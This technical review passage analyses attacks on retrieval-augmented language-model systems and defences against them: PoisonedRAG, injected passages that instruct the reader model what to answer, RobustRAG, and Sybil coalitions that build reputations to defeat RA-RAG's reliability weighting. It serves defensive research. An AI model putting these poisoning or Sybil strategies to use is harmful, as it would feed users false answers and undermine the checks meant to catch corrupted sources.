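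When Sybils are the majority, this mistake leads the system to identify the honest sources as the copiers. Suppose five Sybils name Cook, three honest sources name Altman, and the system has accepted Cook as the true answer. Any two Sybils now share a "true" answer, so the estimated probability of copying between them rises only from 20% to 23%. Any two honest sources share a "false" answer, so the probability for them rises to 91%. Discounting for copying reduces the Sybils' five votes to 3.5 and the honest sources' three votes to 1.3, which widens the Sybils' lead.

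A majority does not always win in this way, because the algorithm initially treats either answer as possibly true, and Sybils that agree on everything look suspicious from the start. In one simulation, Dong and colleagues added falsifiers to 25 other sources, 20 of which were copiers. All the falsifiers gave the same false answer to each question under attack. On the other questions, one falsifier chose its own answers, and the rest copied some or all of them and picked any remaining answers at random.

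| First falsifier's errors on other questions | Share of its answers the rest copied | Answers under attack | Falsifiers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 | more than 1,000 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | more than 1,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | about 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| 0% | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 0% | 80% | 5 | more than 700 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | at most 100 |

The falsifiers' behavior on other questions mattered far more than their number. A thousand identical falsifiers failed, while six succeeded because they varied enough to look independent. Four were enough when the first was otherwise always right, because the algorithm treated it as an authority.

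These results fit the symmetry argument. Copy detection still uses only votes, with the added assumption that colluders resemble each other more than honest sources do. An attacker can break that assumption by giving each Sybil a different record. The simulation was also easier for the defender than a typical retrieval system would be, because every source answered every question. A copy detector has very little to compare when a site makes only one or two claims.

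### Earning trust before lying

A site can also earn a good record honestly, or at least with little effort. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google study with the same first author as the work on copying, proposed scoring websites by the correctness of their facts rather than by their links. The researchers used 2.8 billion facts, extracted from the web by software, to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Because the software can misread pages, their model estimates whether a false fact comes from the page or from the software. The researchers report that a manual check of some of the results supported the method.

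Such a score makes it harder to benefit from popularity alone, but true facts are easy to copy. A site that copies 999 facts from an encyclopedia and adds one false claim is 99.9% accurate, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right about the one question an attacker cares about.

Miao and others described a similar strategy for crowdsourcing in 2018. Their malicious workers usually agree with the majority, which raises their estimated reliability, and save their false labels for items where these might change the result. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), Fang, Sun and colleagues studied tasks with numerical answers, such as rating the emotion in a text from −100 to 100.

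One of the two systems they attacked, called CRH, repeatedly calculates a weighted average of the ratings for each item and then updates the weights:

weight of worker u = ln(total error of all workers / error of worker u)

A worker's error is the sum of squared distances between their ratings and the current averages. If the workers' errors total 100, a worker with an error of 20 has a weight of 1.6, and one with an error of 5 has a weight of 3.0. A worker can therefore gain influence just by staying close to the average. The other system, GTM, estimates how much each worker's ratings vary around the averages and gives more weight to workers whose ratings vary less.

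Fang and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks some target items and looks for malicious ratings that move those items' averages as far as possible while staying within the range of the honest ratings. In the main version, the attacker knows the method and every honest rating. In a weaker version, the attacker sees only some of the ratings on the target items, and the damage grows with the share they see.

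The resulting malicious workers gave up on some target items, where they had little chance of moving the average. They rated these items as everyone else did, which raised their weight on the remaining targets. When 20% of the workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers, so an operator who removed the lowest-weighted workers would have removed honest ones.

On a dataset of 700 texts, each rated by ten of 38 workers, the attack raised the average squared error on the target items to 93.69 when 10% of the workers were malicious. That corresponds to a typical shift of about ten points on a 200-point scale. The attack needed only about one malicious rating for every ten honest ones, and honest workers were in the majority on every item. Random ratings by the same number of malicious workers did much less damage.

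The same study proposes two defences. One, Median-of-Weighted-Average, sorts the ratings for each item from lowest to highest, divides them into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. Suppose four honest workers give 10, 12, 14 and 16, two malicious ones each give 60, and all have equal weights. The plain average is 28.7. Three groups of two have averages of 11, 15 and 60, so the defence returns 15.

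Maximize Influence of Estimation instead removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It reduced the error further in the tests, but the comparison is not quite fair because the operator had to know that an attack was happening and how many workers were malicious. The method could also remove an honest expert who rightly disagrees with everyone else.

Fang and colleagues found that both defences reduced the damage but could still fail when many workers were malicious. With 30% malicious workers on a dataset of temperature forecasts, the first defence had an average squared error of 14.57, or a typical shift of nearly four degrees. This defence is also difficult to apply to the questions people ask a RAG system, because answers such as "Sam Altman" and "Tim Cook" have no median.

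## 2023 to 2024: Poisoned passages and the first defence by voting

The malicious workers in Fang and colleagues' experiments had to get past a method that estimated their reliability. A standard RAG system doesn't estimate the reliability of its sources, so an attacker only has to get a false passage retrieved and have it change the model's answer.

### Being retrieved and being persuasive

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked the retriever alone. They optimised passages so that the retriever would return them for many unrelated questions, which requires access to the retriever's parameters. The passages are strings of meaningless characters, so they crowd out useful text but contain no false answer for the language model to repeat. When Zou and colleagues tried this attack on their own RAG system, almost everything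 the retriever returned was poisoned, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 1% to 3% of the questions.

Zou and colleagues also optimised texts solely to make a language model give the false answer, without regard to retrieval. The retriever returned almost none of them, so the attack succeeded on at most 2% of the questions.

PoisonedRAG combines the two aims. The attacker picks M target questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, with a false answer Rᵢ for each, and looks for the set of poisoned passages Γ that maximises

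(1/M) × Σ 1[the answer to Qᵢ from the top k passages of D ∪ Γ is Rᵢ]

Here D is the original collection, and the bracket is 1 if the attack works on question i and 0 otherwise. The expression is the attack success rate. Nobody can search through all possible texts for the best Γ, so Zou and colleagues replace this goal with two conditions that each passage should meet. The retrieval condition requires the passage to rank among the top k for its question. The generation condition requires a language model to give the false answer when this passage is the only one it reads. Each PoisonedRAG passage has one part for each condition.

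The experiments used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three standard sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA come with passages from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO with passages from the web. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer for each question, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. They then inserted five poisoned passages per question, and the retriever returned five passages for each question. The table shows the results for an attacker without access to the retriever.

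| Question set | Passages in the collection | Correct without an attack | Attack success, PaLM 2 as reader | Attack success, range over eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% | 89–96% |

All eight reader models, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, date from 2023 or earlier. The results show that the attack works in principle, but they are a poor guide to how often a current model would repeat the false answer.

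Giving the attacker access to the retriever's parameters made little difference. With PaLM 2 as the reader, the success rates were 97%, 94% and 90%, so keeping the retriever secret would not have protected the system. The false text alone, without the part designed for retrieval, still succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions, 57% of MS-MARCO and 100% of HotpotQA questions, so an ordinary, well-written false paragraph on the right topic can be enough to mislead the system.

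This also explains why the first defences failed. Filtering out passages to which a language model assigns low probability catches gibberish, but GPT-4 had written the false text, so it was as fluent as the rest of the collection. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing because every passage had different wording. Rephrasing the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. Two advanced RAG designs that check whether retrieved passages are relevant or useful still gave the attacker's answer to 70% to 87% of the questions, because the attacker had written the passages to be relevant.

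An operator is also unlikely to notice such an attack by accident. In a test with 1,000 questions the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a poisoned passage for only 0.3%, and none of the answers changed.

### What later tests changed

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks on five standard question sets. Seven were designed to produce a particular false answer, and six to make the system refuse to answer. On the standard collections, the seven targeted attacks succeeded on 51% to 100% of the questions. This supports the basic finding of Zou and colleagues, although the rate for PoisonedRAG itself was lower.

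The picture was different in the collections to which Zhang and colleagues had added many passages with the correct answer. On the largest versions, six of the seven targeted attacks never succeeded on more than 21% of the questions. The exception was CorruptRAG-AK, with 12% to 44%. (The paper's introduction names a sister attack, CorruptRAG-AS, as the one that holds up, but in its results table that attack succeeds on at most 3% of the questions in these collections.)

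The attack succeeded less often on the expanded collections partly because poisoned passages were retrieved less often. On the medium expansion of Natural Questions, retrieval of the PoisonedRAG passages fell by about half, but the attack's success rate fell much further. The poisoned passages that were still retrieved now appeared alongside passages that stated the correct answer, and they had much less effect there than alongside passages that were merely on topic.

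The benchmark also covers seven defences. Changing the prompt or the retrieval step helped against attacks that cause refusals, but did little against targeted ones. Methods for detecting poisoned passages had a negligible effect on most attacks. Combining the two approaches worked best, but still gave only partial protection.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) kept the attack fixed and varied the design of the system. It tested all 432 combinations of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of databases, two passage lengths, two amounts of overlap between neighbouring passages, and two readers. It then used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the results on average. The table shows the largest effects on the exposure rate.

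| Design choice | Compared with | Change in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever that follows links between related documents | Retriever that matches words | −17 points |
| Retriever that compares embeddings | Retriever that matches words | −4 points |
| MS-MARCO questions | HotpotQA questions | −10 points |
| k = 3 | k = 2 | +4 points |
| k = 5 | k = 2 | +9 points |

The advantage of the first two retrievers may be specific to this attack. The poisoned passages shared many words with the question, which helps them most when the retriever matches words. Pereira and colleagues limit their conclusion to the strategy they tested. Passage length and overlap, which operators often adjust, were not among the five largest effects on any of the three retrieval measures.

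The arrangement of databases is more relevant to coordinated sources. Some configurations searched a second copy of the same database. When the attacker had poisoned only one copy, the poisoned passage ranked about 1.7 places lower on average than in a system with a single database. Poisoning the second copy as well moved the passage back up by about 1.6 places, which removed nearly all of the benefit. The choice of reader and the arrangement of databases also strongly affected whether the attack succeeded.

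A larger k makes it more likely that the system retrieves a poisoned passage, but it also brings in more unpoisoned passages, which can dilute the attack. Which effect matters more depends on how the system combines the passages.

### One passage can be enough

Zou and colleagues also fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five that the reader received. The table gives the attack success rates for the attacker without access to the retriever.

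| Poisoned passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single poisoned passage succeeded about half the time, but a majority of poisoned passages helped the attack considerably. The increase from one passage to three is much larger here than the ten points Li and colleagues measured, so the effect of extra poisoned passages probably depends on the reader model and on the honest passages next to them.

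*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker who controlled one passage in ten, using GPT-3.5 and two open models with seven billion parameters each, Mistral and Llama 2. The poisoned passage repeated its false text ten times. The models gave the attacker's answer 32% to 80% of the time on questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, and 14% to 38% of the time on Natural Questions. They probably gave the attacker's answer less often on Natural Questions because their training had covered more of the answers. Without any passages, Mistral answered 30% of the Natural Questions correctly but only 8% of the news questions.

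A passage can also contain an instruction telling the reader what to answer, instead of false evidence. Tran and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of attack, called prompt injection. When Xiang and colleagues tested one such passage among ten, the attack succeeded on 66% to 97% of the questions from the two sets. The nine unpoisoned passages had little effect because the system had pasted all ten into the same input and the reader followed the instruction.

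### RobustRAG: a separate answer from each passage

Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG so that a poisoned passage cannot affect how the reader uses the others. The reader answers from one passage at a time, so ten passages give ten separate answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt only its own answer, whether it contains false evidence or an instruction.

The system then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. This doesn't work well for free text, because "Sam Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman" would count as different answers. RobustRAG has two other methods for free-text questions.

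The first method combines keywords:

1. The reader answers from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. The system discards the "don't know" replies, which leaves n answers.
3. It extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't increase the count.
4. It keeps the keywords that occur in at least μ answers, where μ is the smaller of αn and β.
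5. The reader receives the question and the remaining keywords, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. Suppose six of ten passages lead to answers naming Sam Altman, three lead to "I don't know", and one poisoned passage leads to "Tim Cook". Then n is 7 and the threshold μ is 1.4, so "Sam Altman" stays with a count of 6 and "Tim Cook" drops out with a count of 1.

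If a second poisoned passage replaces one of the unhelpful ones, n is 8 and μ is 1.6. "Tim Cook" now has a count of 2, so both names reach the last step and the outcome is uncertain. Stricter settings of α = 0.4 and β = 4 would raise μ to 3.2 and remove "Tim Cook" again. But they would also remove a correct answer that appeared in only three of the eight responses, so higher thresholds make the system more robust but somewhat less accurate.

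The second method combines predictions from the passages while the reader writes its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. RobustRAG calculates these probabilities separately for each passage and adds them up. If nine honest passages each give "Sam" a probability of 0.8 and "Tim" a probability of 0.05, the totals are 7.2 and 0.45. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, one poisoned passage can raise the total for "Tim" to at most 1.45, which is still far below the total for "Sam".

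If the leading token is ahead of the second by a margin of η or less, the system ignores the passages for this step and uses the token the reader predicts without them. Xiang and colleagues set η to 0 for short answers and to 1 or 4 for biographies of several sentences. In longer texts, many words follow from the sentence so far, and the attacker cannot influence words the reader predicts without passages. This method needs the model's probabilities at every step. The researchers did not use it with GPT-3.5 because it would have required too many calls to OpenAI's API.

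### How the certificate works

Testing a defence against known attacks can make it look safer than it is, since somebody may later find a better attack. A certificate avoids this by proving a minimum answer quality, τ, for every set of k′ corrupted passages. The attacker may know everything about the system, write anything in the corrupted passages and place them anywhere in the ranking. For a question with one right answer, τ is 1 if the system is certain to get it right and 0 otherwise.

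The proof is simplest for a majority vote. The k′ injected passages push the k′ lowest-ranked honest passages out of the context, so k − k′ honest passages remain. Because the reader sees each passage alone, the answers from these passages stay the same whatever the attacker does. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The winner is therefore safe if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

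where both counts include only the remaining honest passages.

Suppose k is 10 and the question is multiple-choice. In the ideal case, all ten unpoisoned passages name Altman. In a more realistic case, seven name Altman, the tenth contains no answer, and the third and seventh name Mira Murati, who held the job for a few days in 2023.

| Corrupted passages | Ideal case: Altman against others | Certified? | Realistic case: Altman against Murati | Certified? |
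|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 0 | yes, 9 > 1 | 7 to 2 | yes, 5 > 1 |
| 3 | 7 to 0 | yes, 7 > 3 | 5 to 2 | no, 3 = 3 |
| 6 | 4 to 0 | no, 4 < 6 | 3 to 1 | no, 2 < 6 |

In the realistic case with three corrupted passages, an attacker who wanted the answer "Tim Cook" would lose by 5 votes to 3, but the same three votes for Murati would produce a tie at 5. The certificate fails because it has to hold whatever the attacker does. An honest mistake or an outdated page therefore helps the attacker. With six corrupted passages, Cook wins in both cases, by 6 to 4 and 6 to 3. Even if every honest passage is right, a certificate requires k − k′ > k′, so a system with ten passages can tolerate at most four corrupted ones.

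For keywords, the certificate sorts the words from the honest answers into three groups: those common enough to stay whatever the attacker does, those too rare to stay even with the attacker's help, and those in between. The attacker controls only which words from the middle group stay. The procedure tries every combination of these words, generates the final answer for each and takes the worst one. If the middle group has more than 15 words, and so more than 32,768 combinations, the procedure skips this search and counts the question as uncertified.

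The certification procedure for the token method checks each token as the reader generates the answer. If the leading token is ahead by more than η + k′, the attacker cannot change it. If the lead is somewhat smaller, the attacker may be able to make the system switch to the token predicted without passages, so the procedure follows both continuations. This produces a tree of possible answers, from which the procedure again takes the worst. If the attacker could introduce a token of their own choice at any point, certification fails.

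These calculations require the honest passages and the correct answer, which researchers have for a test set but an operator does not have when a user asks a question. The certificates therefore measure the system's robustness on the test set and do not guarantee the individual answers that users receive.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues used Google Search to retrieve ten passages for each of 100 questions per set. The table shows the results for RealtimeQA questions with short answers and one corrupted passage. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is certain to answer correctly. The last two columns show the results when the researchers attacked the system with false evidence.

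| Reader and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no defence | 69% | 0% | 16% | 80% |
| Mistral, keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% | 15% |
| Mistral, token probabilities | 62% | 37% | 56% | 11% |
| Llama 2, no defence | 61% | 0% | 9% | 76% |
| Llama 2, keywords | 64% | 34% | 64% | 11% |
| Llama 2, token probabilities | 61% | 31% | 60% | 3% |
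| GPT-3.5, no defence | 65% | 0% | 52% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 56% | 38% | 52% | 5% |

For Mistral with keywords, the measured accuracy under attack is almost twice the certified accuracy. The certified figure is lower because it covers attacks that nobody has tried, and because it counts a question as a failure when the proof fails for technical reasons, such as having too many keywords to check. The true accuracy against the best possible attack is between the two figures.

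Majority voting gave better guarantees on multiple-choice questions, where certified accuracy was 69% to 71% and clean accuracy was 76% to 81%. Certified accuracy on short-answer Natural Questions was only 26% to 37%. The defence lowered clean accuracy only slightly in most of these tests, but GPT-3.5 lost nine points on the news questions. The loss was larger for biographies, which another language model graded from 0 to 100. Mistral's average score without an attack fell from 78 to between 63 and 71, depending on the method.

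The guarantee weakens gradually as more passages are corrupted. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was still above 50% with three of ten passages corrupted, but fell to zero with five.

The guarantee is also weaker if the attacker can edit existing passages, as on Wikipedia. An injected passage pushes out only the lowest-ranked honest one, but an edit can replace the most useful one. With one edited passage, certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on the multiple-choice questions and from 38% to 28% on the short-answer news questions. This threat is realistic, since Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

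Reading passages separately made RobustRAG 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than ordinary RAG. The increase is less than tenfold because each of the ten calls handles only one passage. A more basic limitation is that some questions require facts from several passages. For example, finding the age of a company's founder may require one page that names the founder and another that gives their date of birth. Neither passage alone leads to the answer, so there is nothing to vote on. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but did not test this. They also let operators put several passages into each group, which raised Mistral's clean accuracy from 62% to 69% with groups of three. But larger groups mean fewer votes, and one poisoned passage can corrupt its whole group.

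### A minority of the retrieved passages

RobustRAG can give a guarantee only if the honest passages that contain the answer outnumber the corrupted ones. A context with four corrupted passages, three that contain the answer and three that are only on topic doesn't meet this condition, even though most of the passages are honest. Xiang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a trusted search engine. They ignore each passage's rank and date because an attacker can manipulate them, although later voting methods take rank into account.

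The assumption is about the retrieved passages, so it can fail even when poisoned passages are a tiny minority of the collection. Zou and colleagues inserted five poisoned passages per question, and when they retrieved more than five passages, the results included nearly all the poisoned ones. With k = 10, the attacker would therefore control half of the retrieved passages, the point at which RobustRAG's certified accuracy reaches zero.

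An operator could retrieve 20 passages, so that the same five poisoned ones would make up only a quarter. The system would then need at least six honest passages with the correct answer to outvote them, and more if some of the others are wrong. Xiang and colleagues found that retrieving more than ten passages brought little further improvement, because lower-ranked passages usually add less relevant information. An attacker can easily go from five poisoned passages to ten, since Zou and colleagues needed fewer than three calls to GPT-4, on average, to write each one.

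Reading passages separately doesn't make each of these poisoned passages less effective either. PoisonedRAG's generation condition already requires a passage to produce the false answer when the language model sees nothing else, so each one is likely to result in a vote for that answer.

RobustRAG also counts passages rather than sources. Giving each site one vote instead would not stop an attacker with several Sybil sites. Experiments in 2026 confirmed that coalitions defeat RobustRAG. The operator cannot check in advance whether a question is safe, because that requires knowing how many of the retrieved passages are corrupted.

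## October 2024 to 2025: Reliability estimates enter retrieval

RobustRAG gives passages from careless and careful sites equal weight. In October 2024, Hwang and colleagues posted Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG), a method that gives each source one vote, weighted by an estimate of how often that source is right. The peer-reviewed version appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

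RA-RAG estimates how reliable each source is without needing reliability labels. It sends the same questions to all the sources and compares their answers, as truth discovery did with websites and crowd workers.

### A separate answer from each source

RA-RAG searches each source's documents separately, and the reader writes one answer per source from the retrieved passages. If a source has nothing relevant, the reader should reply "I don't know", and the source has no vote on that question.

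The reader may have learned the answer in training. If the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and a site about Apple's shops has only irrelevant passages, the reader might still output "Sam Altman", and the site would get credit for an answer it doesn't contain. RA-RAG therefore discards answers that the passages don't support. This filter doesn't stop false claims, because a page that names Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO supports the answer "Tim Cook".

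The system also groups answers that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't split the vote.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The system estimates reliability before any user asks a question, using a set of fact-checking queries whose answers it doesn't know. Hwang and colleagues used 200 of them. The system then runs the iterative weighted majority vote of Li and Yu, which starts with equal weights and alternates between choosing answers and reweighting the sources. The estimated reliability of source i is

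wᵢ = (queries on which source i gave the chosen answer) / (queries that source i answered)

and its weight in the next vote is

vᵢ = N·wᵢ − 1

where N is the number of sources.

Suppose one of nine sources answers 150 queries and agrees with the chosen answer on 120. Its reliability is 0.8, and its weight is 9 × 0.8 − 1 = 6.2. A source that agrees one time in ten gets a weight of −0.1, so its support counts slightly against an answer.

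Li and Yu warned that the procedure can fall into a "local optimal trap", in which a bad first vote leads to bad weights that keep confirming it. They weighted each source by L·w − 1, where w is the source's estimated reliability and L is the number of possible answers. A source that guesses at random is right 1/L of the time, so this formula gives it a weight of exactly 0. RA-RAG replaces L with N, the number of sources, perhaps because a free-text question has no fixed list of options. A source therefore gets a positive weight whenever its reliability exceeds 1/N, and that threshold falls as the number of sources grows.

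A source that guesses randomly among ten possible answers has a reliability of 0.1. The table compares its weight with that of a source that is right 90% of the time.

| Number of sources | Weight of the guesser | Weight of the reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 100 | 9 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 899 |

An attacker can therefore increase its Sybils' combined weight by creating more of them. For example, ten honest sources might each have a reliability of 0.9, while 100 Sybils guess at random on the fact-checking queries. If the system estimates every source's reliability correctly, each honest source gets a weight of 98 and each Sybil a weight of 10. If the Sybils then all give the same false answer to a user's question, they win by 1,000 to 980. With Li and Yu's formula and L = 10, the Sybils would have no weight, however many there were.

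### Consulting only the most reliable sources

RA-RAG doesn't normally hold a vote among all sources, though, because that would take too much computation. With 1,000 sources, every user question would require up to 1,000 searches and 1,000 calls to the reader.

Instead, the system checks sources from most to least reliable and stops when it has found κ sources with relevant documents (κ, or kappa, is a different number from the k in top-k). Only these sources count in the weighted vote, with their weights from the estimation stage. If the most reliable source is a medical encyclopedia with nothing about OpenAI, the system skips it.

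With κ = 10, this selection would defeat the random guessers in the last example, because the system would consult only the ten honest sources. Selection also makes the order of the sources matter more than their weights, which an attacker can exploit in a different way.

The estimation stage still requires a lot of computation. Answering 200 queries from each of 1,000 sources takes up to 200,000 calls to the reader, although the operator can make these calls in advance and reuse the estimates for all later questions.

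### Tests with simulated and real sources

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on three standard question sets. None of these includes sources of known reliability, so they simulated sources by giving each one a mixture of correct and false documents. Their published code, ml-postech's *RA-RAG*, has scripts for two ways of setting the reliabilities. One draws them from a beta distribution, which produces a range of values between 0 and 1. The other, called "adversary-hammer", mixes adversaries with reliable sources, which crowdsourcing researchers call "hammers".

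RA-RAG consistently outperformed the comparison methods when sources differed in reliability. The researchers also increased the number of simulated sources to 1,000 and reported that consulting only the selected sources kept computation manageable without lowering accuracy.

They also estimated the reliability of real sources and compared the results with the true values.

| Source | Estimated reliability | True reliability | Error |
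|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.165 | +0.010 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.606 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.738 | −0.078 |

The estimates put the sources in the right order and were all within eight percentage points of the true values. If these were the only three sources in a system, the estimates would give weights of −0.48, 0.62 and 0.98, compared with −0.51, 0.82 and 1.21 from the true values. Both sets would give the same result in any vote. This is encouraging evidence that agreement can identify a careless source in practice. None of the three was set up to raise its score before giving a false answer, so the test doesn't cover coordinated sources.

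### Adversaries that lie independently

Hwang and colleagues' experiment with adversaries looks more relevant. They varied the number of adversaries among nine sources from one to seven, so adversaries were a clear majority in some runs. A reader could easily conclude that RA-RAG can withstand a majority of hostile sources.

According to an appendix to their paper, each simulated adversary is right 10% of the time and otherwise draws one of nine false answers at random, independently of the other adversaries. Asked who OpenAI's CEO is, one adversary might name Tim Cook, another Bill Gates and a third Elon Musk.

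An adversary of this kind guesses at random among ten answers, one right and nine false, giving each 10% of the time. Li and Yu's formula would assign it a weight of 0. It is much less dangerous than a member of a coalition.

The difference shows in how often two sources agree. The following figures are calculated, not experimental, and assume that an honest source is right 90% of the time.

| Pair of sources | Agreement if adversaries lie independently | Agreement if adversaries share a lie |
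|---|---|---|
| Two honest sources | 81% | 81% |
| One honest source and one adversary | 10% | 10% |
| Two adversaries | 10% | 82% |

When adversaries lie independently, only the honest sources agree with each other regularly. Even two honest sources among seven adversaries would stand out, because they would agree on four out of five queries, while every other pair would agree on one in ten. The correct answer would get 2.5 votes on average, and each false answer about 0.7. The honest pair won't win every query in the first round, but it will win more often than any adversary, and the weights should then shift in its favour.

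When the seven adversaries share a false answer, they agree with each other as often as the honest sources do, and they outnumber the honest sources. The false answer gets about 6.3 votes on average, and the correct one gets 2.5. Five adversaries out of nine sources would be enough to put the false answer ahead.

The published results with five to seven adversaries therefore show that RA-RAG can find a few good sources among many independent bad ones, which is useful for a collection full of careless blogs. The results provide very little evidence about Sybils, and neither of the two scripts in ml-postech's repository covers colluding adversaries.

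### Four Sybils and three honest sources

The published equations show what would happen if the adversaries colluded. The calculations here and in the next part are arithmetic, and nobody has tested them in experiments on RA-RAG.

Three honest sources answer every fact-checking query correctly. Four Sybils all give the same false answer to each query. All weights start at 1, so the false answer wins each query by 4 votes to 3.

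The system now compares every source with the winning answers. The Sybils match all of them, so their reliability is 1 and their weight is 7 × 1 − 1 = 6. The honest sources match none, so their reliability is 0 and their weight is −1. In the next round, the false answers win by 24 to −3. After that, the estimates stop changing, and the honest sources remain rated as always wrong.

With only two Sybils, the honest sources win the first round 3 to 2. Because there are now five sources, each honest one then gets a weight of 4 and each Sybil gets −1, so the correct answers win the next round 12 to −2.

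| Honest sources | Sybils | First vote, truth to lie | Honest weight | Sybil weight | Second vote, truth to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 to 2 | 4 | −1 | 12 to −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 to 4 | −1 | 6 | −3 to 24 |

Adding two more Sybils turns a nearly perfect defence into one that relies only on the attacker's sources. By the symmetry argument, no change to the formula can fix this if votes are the system's only input.

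Selecting the κ best sources makes no difference here either. With κ = 4, the system would consult exactly the four Sybils.

This attack has two requirements that a patient attacker can avoid. The Sybils need false documents on all 200 queries, though the attacker normally doesn't know which queries the operator will use. They also need to outnumber the honest sources that answer those queries.

### Well-behaved Sybils at the top of the list

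Suppose sixteen honest sources are right 90% of the time, and the system estimates this correctly. Four Sybils copy facts from a good encyclopedia onto their sites, so they answer all 200 fact-checking queries correctly. Each also publishes one false page that names Tim Cook as OpenAI's CEO, but none of the queries is about who holds that job.

With 20 sources, an honest source gets a weight of 20 × 0.9 − 1 = 17, and a Sybil gets only slightly more, 20 × 1 − 1 = 19. If all 20 sources voted and the sixteen honest ones all got the question right, they would beat the four Sybils by 272 to 76. Five correct honest sources would be enough to win.

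But RA-RAG first consults the sources with the highest estimated reliability. With κ = 4, it stops after the top four because they all have a relevant page. The attacker controls all four, so it wins by 76 to 0 with only a fifth of the sources, and RA-RAG never consults an honest one.

The operator could consult more sources:

| Sources consulted (κ) | Weight for the lie | Weight for the truth |
|---|---|---|
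| 4 | 76 | 0 |
| 6 | 76 | 34 |
| 8 | 76 | 68 |
| 9 | 76 | 85 |
| 20 | 76 | 272 |

The honest sources win once κ reaches 9, assuming that all those consulted are right. Raising κ to 9 more than doubles the reader calls per question, and the attacker can respond by adding Sybils. With eight Sybils, the operator would have to consult 17 sources. Fifteen Sybils would outvote the sixteen honest sources by 450 to 430 even in a full vote, because each Sybil has a better record than any honest source.

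Li and Yu derived their weight as a linear approximation to the ideal logarithmic one, and it rewards a nearly perfect record less. With ten possible answers, the ideal weight is 4.4 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 7.5 for one that is right 99.5% of the time, which is 1.7 times as much. With the linear weight, a Sybil in the example has only 1.12 times the weight of an honest source. The selection step loses this benefit because it sorts sources by reliability and ignores the size of the gap, so any advantage puts the Sybils at the top.

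More fact-checking queries make this worse. If each source answered only ten queries, an honest source with a true reliability of 90% would still get all ten right about 35% of the time, so five or six of the sixteen honest sources would tie with the Sybils. With 200 queries, the chance that an honest source gets everything right is less than one in a billion, so the more precise estimate would almost certainly rank the Sybils above all sixteen honest sources.

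The attacker may not need to copy a whole encyclopedia. Queries that a source doesn't answer don't count against it, so the formula gives a reliability of 100% to a site that answers one query correctly and doesn't answer the other 199. An operator could require a minimum number of answers, or add some imaginary wrong answers to every source's record. Either would lower the scores of honest sites that cover only a narrow subject.

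Copy detection wouldn't expose these Sybils during the estimation stage either, because they share only true answers.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Hwang and colleagues point out that RA-RAG estimates reliability offline, before users ask questions. A source that changes afterwards keeps its old weight until the operator runs the estimation again, whether it is a news site that lays off its fact-checkers or a Sybil that starts publishing false claims after building a reputation.

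They also mention hijacked accounts. An attacker who takes over a trusted account gets its weight without having to publish anything true first. Fang and colleagues had listed bribery, hacked computers and stolen credentials as ways to compromise honest workers in crowdsourcing. Making new identities hard to register doesn't prevent this, because the hijacked identity and its record are real.

Specialised topics are also a problem, because few sources cover them and there is little to cross-check. If only three of 20 sources cover a rare disease and two of those are Sybils, the Sybils have a majority on every query about it, although they make up a tenth of the system. The reader and the user are also less likely to notice a false answer on such topics.

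### Checking against known answers

The most direct fix for the example with three honest sources is to use fact-checking queries with known answers, so that the system compares each source with the correct answer instead of the winning one. The honest sources would then get a weight of 6 and the Sybils a weight of −1, and adding more Sybils would not reverse this.

Somebody has to write the questions, verify the answers and replace them when the facts change. The questions also have to stay secret, or an attacker could prepare for them. The check is only as broad as the questions. It would still rate the well-behaved Sybils as perfect, since they would answer every question correctly.

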